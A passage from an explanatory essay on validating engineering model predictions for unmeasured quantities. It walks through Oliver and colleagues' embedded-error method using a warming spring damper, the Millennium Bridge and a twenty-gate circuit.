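Kennedy and O'Hagan's correction applies to the measured quantity, but a decision often depends on a different one. If engineers have measured only how far a beam bends, they have no data for estimating a separate correction to the load at which it breaks. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) therefore puts the error term inside the model, in the part that causes the error.

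Their method works for models that combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable "embedded" models. For a building, the theory is mechanics, and one embedded model describes how steel stretches under load. The engineers add an uncertain error term to the steel model. This uncertainty then passes through the theory to every output, including quantities nobody has measured.

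This arrangement also makes some extrapolation legitimate. Even if nobody has tested a building of the new shape, the embedded model stays within its tested range as long as no piece of steel in the building stretches further than the laboratory samples did, so only the reliable theory has to extrapolate. *Model Discrepancy*, a set of teaching slides, similarly warns that Gaussian-process corrections are inaccurate for extrapolation and recommends putting the uncertainty into the components that the modeller does not trust.

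Oliver and colleagues assess a prediction in three stages. They first calibrate the embedded models and their error terms, then check that all the data are plausible outcomes of the complete model. In the last stage, predictive assessment, they examine whether those tests were demanding enough. If the prediction is sensitive to some parameter or embedded model but the validation data are not, the tests have not adequately checked that part of the model, and the prediction is unreliable unless other good evidence supports it.

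### A damper that warms up

They illustrate the method with a weight on a spring. A damper, a device filled with fluid, slows the weight down. Newton's second law is the reliable theory:

mass × acceleration = −kx − cv

where x is the weight's position and v its velocity. The embedded models are the spring force, −kx, and the damping force, −cv, with k and c constant. (This c has nothing to do with the novelty of a test.) In the system that produces the artificial data, the damper's fluid warms up as it moves, so c changes over time. The engineers measure the positions of weights with masses of 1 and 2, and want to predict the maximum speed of a weight with a mass of 5.

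Oliver and colleagues consider three groups of engineers with different knowledge. The first group is confident in the model. It fits k and c to the data for the lighter weight and gets a k of about 2.95, close to the true value of 3. The predicted positions are also nearly right, but several readings fall so far outside the stated uncertainty that their plausibility is about one in a million or less. The engineers must therefore reject the model for this prediction. The errors are small, but the engineers cannot explain them and so cannot tell how large they would be for a heavier weight.

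Another group suspects the damper but does not know what is wrong with it, so it lets c vary at random by as much as the data require. Oliver and colleagues conclude that this group still cannot justify a prediction for a mass of 5, however well the model fits, because the unknown cause might have a larger effect on a heavier mass.

The last group has noticed that the damper gets warm. It uses the same equations and the same random c, but can reason about the cause. A heavier weight should lose energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature, and therefore c, should vary less. If so, the uncertainty fitted to the lightest weight is more than wide enough for a heavier one. The data support this. When the engineers fit the two weights separately, the standard deviation of c falls from 0.041 with a mass of 1 to 0.023 with a mass of 2. They then predict the maximum speed for a mass of 5, and the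 true value is well within the predicted range.

The last two groups have the same model and position measurements. Only the observation that the damper gets warm justifies the prediction, and no statistical analysis of the positions could have replaced it. Oliver and colleagues invented the system and knew what was wrong with the damper, so the example shows how the reasoning works but not how often engineers with a real machine would find the right explanation.

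The method can also help when nobody has found an explanation. Suppose the designers of the Millennium Bridge had modelled its sideways movement using the forces of people walking on a pavement, and had checked the model by shaking the empty bridge. Predictive assessment would have shown that the prediction depended heavily on the walkers, who were absent from the test, before anyone suspected that a moving deck affects how people walk. However, the check on the tested range might have given false reassurance. If the model had predicted that the deck would barely move, the walkers would have seemed to be on a nearly still surface, as they were in the pavement tests.

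Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a phenomenon nobody has recognised, because the model contains no embedded model of it for a sensitivity analysis to vary. The prediction may depend strongly on the phenomenon while the validation data do not, and engineers would then be unable to tell that the data were inadequate. The method can also fail if the supposedly reliable theory is wrong. Oliver and colleagues therefore particularly value tests of the actual system of interest, where people may notice effects they did not anticipate.

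### The methods applied to one circuit

The methods treat the same omission differently, as the circuit with twenty gates on one power supply shows. Suppose the model assumes a perfectly steady supply, but the real circuit would fail if thirteen gates switched together. An engineer runs ten tests, each with a different group of up to twelve gates switching together, and finds no errors, as the model predicts.

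If the engineer considers each test substantially new, the trust score rises to more than 6,000. Sornette and colleagues would object that the tests resemble one another and should have a lower c. With a c of 1, the score is only about 4, which is more sensible. But the engineer can't tell from either score that thirteen gates are different from twelve. The engineer would have to suspect that the number of gates matters to give the thirteen-gate test the high c it should have.

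A discrepancy term for the number of errors does no better. The discrepancy is zero in all ten tests, so the method predicts a discrepancy close to zero with thirteen gates too. Gaussian processes usually assume that the discrepancy changes smoothly, a poor assumption for a system with a threshold.

The result changes if the engineer also measures the supply voltage, which falls slightly further with each gate that switches. This discrepancy grows smoothly and is already visible with two or three gates. Even if its cause is unknown, extending the trend to thirteen gates gives a larger drop than a gate can tolerate. Engineers can therefore detect signs of an emergent failure long before it happens, if they measure the right quantity.

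Goldstein and colleagues' experiments could reveal the problem without any measurement, but only if the program lets the engineer vary the supply voltage. Otherwise the effect is part of the external discrepancy, and the engineer has to estimate it by judgement.

The prediction from Oliver and colleagues' method depends on which parts of the model the engineer treats as reliable theory and which as doubtful. An engineer who doubts that the supply is steady will add an error term there, calibrate it with the voltage readings, and use the laws of electricity to calculate its effect on a prediction for thirteen gates. If the engineer instead treats the steady supply as reliable theory, they will leave that term out, and none of the ten tests will give them a reason to reconsider.
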